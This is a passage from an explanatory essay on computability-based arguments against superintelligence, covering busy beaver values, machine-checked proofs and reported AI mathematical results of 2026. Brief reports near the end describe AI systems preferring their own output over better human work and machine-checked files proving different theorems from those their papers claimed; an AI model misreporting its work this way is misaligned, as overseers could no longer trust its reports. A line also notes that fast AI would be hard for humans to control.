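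In his response to Walsh, Yampolskiy is right that undecidable problems are irrelevant, but he also suggests avoiding complexity limits by switching to quantum computers or hypercomputation. Computer scientists generally doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer.

Branwen's answer is better because it is compatible with the computational limits. An agent often needs only a good approximation, or a method that works on typical cases. Complexity classes also don't depend on constant factors, so one agent can be thousands of times faster than another even if difficulty grows at the same rate for both. Branwen quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, robots would need only imperfect heuristics that are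 better than ours.

Small advantages can also add up over a long contest. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating, 2882, with the 2016 rating of the program Komodo, 3358. Both players face the same hard game and neither plays it perfectly, but the standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws, Komodo would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time.

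The objection persisted into 2026, when the investor Keith Adams argued in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that fears about AI rest on intuitions about intelligence, while complexity theory has a precise notion of hardness. Complexity theory does have such a notion, but hardness is a property of problems and does not rank the agents that try to solve them. In a parable by Branwen, two worms debate whether anything could be much cleverer than a worm. The worm who believes so points out that the growing difficulty of mazes is "a statement about mazes, not about comparing maze-solvers".

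### Diminishing returns

Premise 5 could still fail if each improvement made the next one much harder. Walsh gives the example of a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last. If the first adds half of the system's original intelligence, the total never exceeds 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 times the original.

Yampolskiy replies that shrinking steps can still add up to an unlimited total, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... . He is right, but it takes 12,367 terms to get past 10, so an unlimited total does not guarantee fast growth. Chalmers answers a similar objection from McDermott by defining each generation as better than the last by at least some fixed amount. The dispute is then whether such generations will keep coming. Chalmers thinks this depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces a proportionate increase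 in the intelligence of what it can design. Neither he nor his critics have established whether the thesis is true.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Branwen criticizes, quantified the pessimistic view. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's arithmetic also seems wrong. He assumes that a team with intelligence 1 built an AI with intelligence 2. The AI can put in twice the effort in the same time, so under the square law its successor should reach 2√2, or about 2.8. Later successors would reach about 3.4, 3.7 and so on. Growth would not run away, but it would still approach four times the intelligence of the whole team.

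The reply to Wiedermann still works if improvement eventually levels off, provided it does so far above the human level and not just above it. Diminishing returns alone don't determine where it would level off. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* follows Bostrom in treating the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to that effort. This is a useful way to state the question, but answering it still requires measuring recalcitrance.

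### Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

Walsh also argued that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a faster-thinking dog is unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn the game. The second suggestion is speculation, as he more or less admits. A better answer is that the reply to Wiedermann starts from a machine at the human level, which Wiedermann was willing to grant. The dog example shows at most that speed won't get a machine to that level, so it has little bearing on an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster.

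Hall found it difficult not to call his 1,000-fold machine "strictly more powerful than human", but he kept its speed separate from its ability to learn. He suspected that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself without limit. He noted that people generally think Newton and Einstein saw things that others would have missed however much time they had. Yet he ended up closer to Wiedermann than this suggests, concluding that if human intelligence is universal (there is no limit to what it can learn), machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively", and we could in theory learn whatever they discover.

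Hutter asks whether, of two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs, the faster one is more intelligent. If agents and their surroundings speed up together, the agents won't notice any change. If only the agent speeds up, it can reason for longer before each decision and will usually decide better, so Hutter finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Chalmers suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then stipulating which count as gains in "intelligence".

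Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Hall's machine is an example of the first, and Chalmers's one-second Manhattan Project combines the first two. Someone who counts only the third can reject both examples, but their position then depends on better algorithms also being out of reach, and Wiedermann's argument gives no reason to think they are. Even if speed alone doesn't count as superintelligence, it still matters, because a large difference in speed would make it very hard for humans to control such a system, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out.

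### Learnability

A good algorithm may exist that no human or machine can find. For systems that learn from data, this is a more serious difficulty than computability. Michael Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the limit they involve. Some hold that human-level language is uncomputable, others that it is computable but would take far too long, and others that a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. The rest hold that the models cannot represent what they would need to, or that language is not a computational process at all.

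Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability, including some that seem to be about something stronger. For example, Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. Large enough neural networks can in principle represent such a model, so the question is whether they can learn one from text, even though the argument looks like a claim about what they can represent.

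Wiedermann's argument doesn't fit well into any of these groups, because he thinks machines may well reach the human level. But anyone who doubts premise 5 would do better to argue from learnability than from computability, and such doubts can be tested. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that neither GPT-2, an early language model, nor any other system trained purely on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do it.

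Formal proofs of unlearnability have been less successful. Iris van Rooij and colleagues published one for human-level AI in 2024. According to Guerzhoy, it shows only that some functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions from complexity theory, not that human-level language is one of them.

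## Observed results: busy beaver values and machine-found proofs

The busy beaver number S(k) is the longest run of any halting k-state machine on a blank tape. As Wiedermann wrote, mathematicians in 2012 knew its value only for k below five. Specialists did not expect to get much further. Radó had called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963. Allen Brady, who settled that case twenty years later, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5) = 47,176,870, but an online group of mostly amateurs proved it in 2024.

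### The fifth busy beaver number

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group proved the value. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, so the remaining task was to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up a website, bbchallenge.org, for people to work on this together. Hundreds took part, most of them without an academic post and some anonymously.

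There are about 16.7 trillion five-state rule tables if all halting instructions count as one, but the group had to examine only 181,385,789 machines. They started with an empty table and ran it until it needed a missing rule. They then made a copy for each way of filling the gap and repeated the process with the copies. This method skips rules that a machine would never use, and tables that differ from one already included only in the names of their states.

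The group sorted these with "deciders", programs that each try to settle a large family of machines and may leave the rest undecided. Halting machines were easy, since a computer can run them to the end. To show that a machine never halts, most deciders look for a set of configurations (the state, the tape and the head's position) that contains the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. This set can be much larger than the set of configurations the machine visits, which makes it easier to find. Similarly, a counter that starts at 1 and goes up in twos will never show 100, because it shows only odd numbers. One decider of this kind settled slightly more than 99.87% of the machines that were not simple loops.

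All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof combined two years of the group's work with many new ideas. Coq checks a proof that the deciders never give a wrong answer, then generates the machines and runs the deciders itself. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A sceptic who trusts Coq has to read only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

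Anyone who knows S(5) can decide whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. The test works even on the machine that takes 10^51 steps to reach its loop. But the test became available only after the group had settled every machine by other means.

### Why the axioms run out

S is uncomputable only as a whole sequence. Finding S(5) required determining whether each of a finite number of machines halts, and people could invent new methods for the difficult ones. Radó's theorem implies only that no fixed collection of methods is enough for every k.

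The same problem arises for any fixed set of consistent axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. One can build a Turing machine that derives one theorem after another from these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. This machine has some number of states, k, and it never halts, because the axioms are consistent.

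Suppose the axioms proved that S(k) = N for some number N. They would also prove that this machine is still running after N steps, since that is a finite calculation. Together these facts imply that the machine never halts, so the axioms would prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The axioms therefore can't prove the value of S(k). They can't prove any later value either, because the same argument works after adding unused states to the machine.

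Researchers compete to find the smallest such machine. Blanchard and colleagues cite one with 748 states for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and smaller ones that were awaiting verification. In February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reported a 493-state machine for a theory stronger than ZFC. ZFC can't prove anything that the stronger theory can't, so it can't determine the value of S(493) either. A September post by the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) gave the record for ZFC as 549. Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't determine even S(20).

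In November, as theHigherGeometer reported, a contributor to this search used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent.

Mathematicians can always adopt stronger axioms, but those also fail to determine some later busy beaver value, and somebody has to judge whether they are consistent. The same is true of a machine that proves theorems, so the limit gives neither mathematicians nor machines an advantage.

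### The sixth busy beaver number

Nobody knows S(6). The longest known run of a six-state machine rose from just over 10^2879 steps in 2007 to more than 10^36,534 by 2012, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that writing this number out in ordinary notation is physically impossible.

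BusyBeaverWiki counted 1,458,704 undecided machines in early May 2023. By 30 October 2026, its page on S(6) listed 1,303, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. AI has contributed more to work on S(6) than it did to S(5), especially on the last thousand machines. The bulletin for September 2026 noted a clear rise in solved machines and attributed much of it to AI solvers.

Some of the remaining machines look extremely hard to decide. One, called Antihydra, tracks a sequence that starts at 8 and replaces each number x by 3x/2 if x is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine halts only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this below 1 in 10^224,000,000, but there is no proof that the machine never halts. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture,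 a notoriously difficult question about a similar sequence. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), deliberately echoing earlier predictions that failed.

In August 2026, BusyBeaverWiki reported, a contributor called carrino used Anthropic's model Claude to prove a value of a function related to S but harder to compute. This "beeping" busy beaver number measures how late a machine can enter a chosen state for the last time, and for four-state machines it is 32,779,478. Whether a machine enters a state only finitely often is a Σ2 question, so even a device that solved the halting problem could not produce the whole sequence. Wiedermann used Σ2 as his upper bound on human power, and carrino and Claude settled a value at that level with an ordinary proof.

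### Searching for proofs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check such a list line by line in finite time. It could also generate every possible text in order of length and check each one. This search eventually finds a proof if the statement has one and otherwise never ends, so provability is in Σ1, like halting.

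Finding proofs therefore needs no super-Turing power, and proving a theorem, however deep, could not make a machine superintelligent in Wiedermann's sense. Exhaustive search is useless in practice, though, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^100 texts of 50 characters, and interesting proofs are far longer. A successful prover has to search a tiny part of this space well, and the results of 2026 are evidence of how well machines now do this.

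### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. Because the hypothesis is true, the machine never halts, so running it could not have settled the question at any speed. A proof settled it in a finite time, which Wiedermann's busy beaver argument does not rule out.

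Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He posted a four-page note, but the proof came only as code for Lean, another proof assistant (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge had guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). So a specialist and a machine found the proof together, and it is hard to say how far either would have got alone.

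The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. In their joint statement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users certified it the next day on four grounds:

1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it beforehand.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
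3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that when he ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo, all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

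Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. A person writing 100 lines of checked code a day would need about 465 years for the original and about two years for the short version. Claude's speed made the first version possible, but most of it was unnecessary, and new mathematical ideas matter more here than speed.

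People are still working out what those ideas are. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and its proof of the main inequality still depended on thirteen unproved assumptions. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have not yet followed the full argument.

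### Thousands of problems at once

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the clearest case of scale. An unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most problems got only a single prompt, far less human guidance than Alpöge gave. No human mathematician could work on that many open problems in so many fields, but the model solved or advanced only 372 of the problems it attempted, about 9%, in 722 manuscripts.

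OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Formal checking would catch a sign error, but a checker confirms only the theorem stated in the file. In about 38 of 290 machine-checked OpenAI files, that theorem differed from the one the paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Lean's users took such care over the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to avoid this kind of mismatch.

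A smaller test separates the effects of scale and method more clearly. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and allowed each system 24 hours with no human input. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model that uses much more computing, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. A system built on a weaker model, Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none, so scale did not make up for a worse method.

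Axiom Math's work on the classification of finite simple groups depended on scale and speed. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, and the human proof fills about 15,000 pages. The company announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had turned the entire proof into a computer-checked one in 24 days, a rate of more than 600 pages a day. A human team with older tools had needed six years to formalize one part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, whose original proof is 255 pages long. The agents exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. They were following a proof that people had already found, so this result is not evidence that machines have better ideas.

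### A better method and its limit

The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n^3 arithmetic operations. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Maier covers both in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The exponent has since been formalized in Lean.

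For n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, n^3 is a trillion operations, n^2.37 is about 3 billion and n^2.25 is 1 billion. People's best method therefore needed about three times as many operations as the optimum at this size, a fairly modest gap, although it grows with n. For the reply to Wiedermann, this is the purest example of a gain from better algorithms. It also counts a little against the premise that human performance is far below the best possible, since people had come quite close on this problem. The lower bound also applies to future machines, so none of them, however intelligent, will find a method with a smaller exponent.

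### Outside mathematics

These results refute the idea that shared limits of computability prevent superhuman performance. Machines subject to the same limits as people have done mathematics that no person had managed in more than a century of trying, and have done other work at a pace no human team could match. The machines' lead is sometimes small. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster reported progress with Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, hours before OpenAI announced its solution in September. Their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

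Good's definition, however, requires a machine to far surpass people in *all* intellectual activities, and mathematics is unusually well suited to machines. A machine can use a proof checker to find out at once whether it has succeeded, and it needs little new data from outside. Both are less true of the tasks that Epoch AI, a research group, took from its own work to test six recent models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks came from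 a single organization, but such weaknesses in judgement would matter in most research jobs.

Forecasting lies in between, because events show who was right, but only after weeks or months. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring and about 20 points a year earlier. The bots have caught up very fast, but the last two rounds don't show them pulling ahead of the professionals, let alone far surpassing them.
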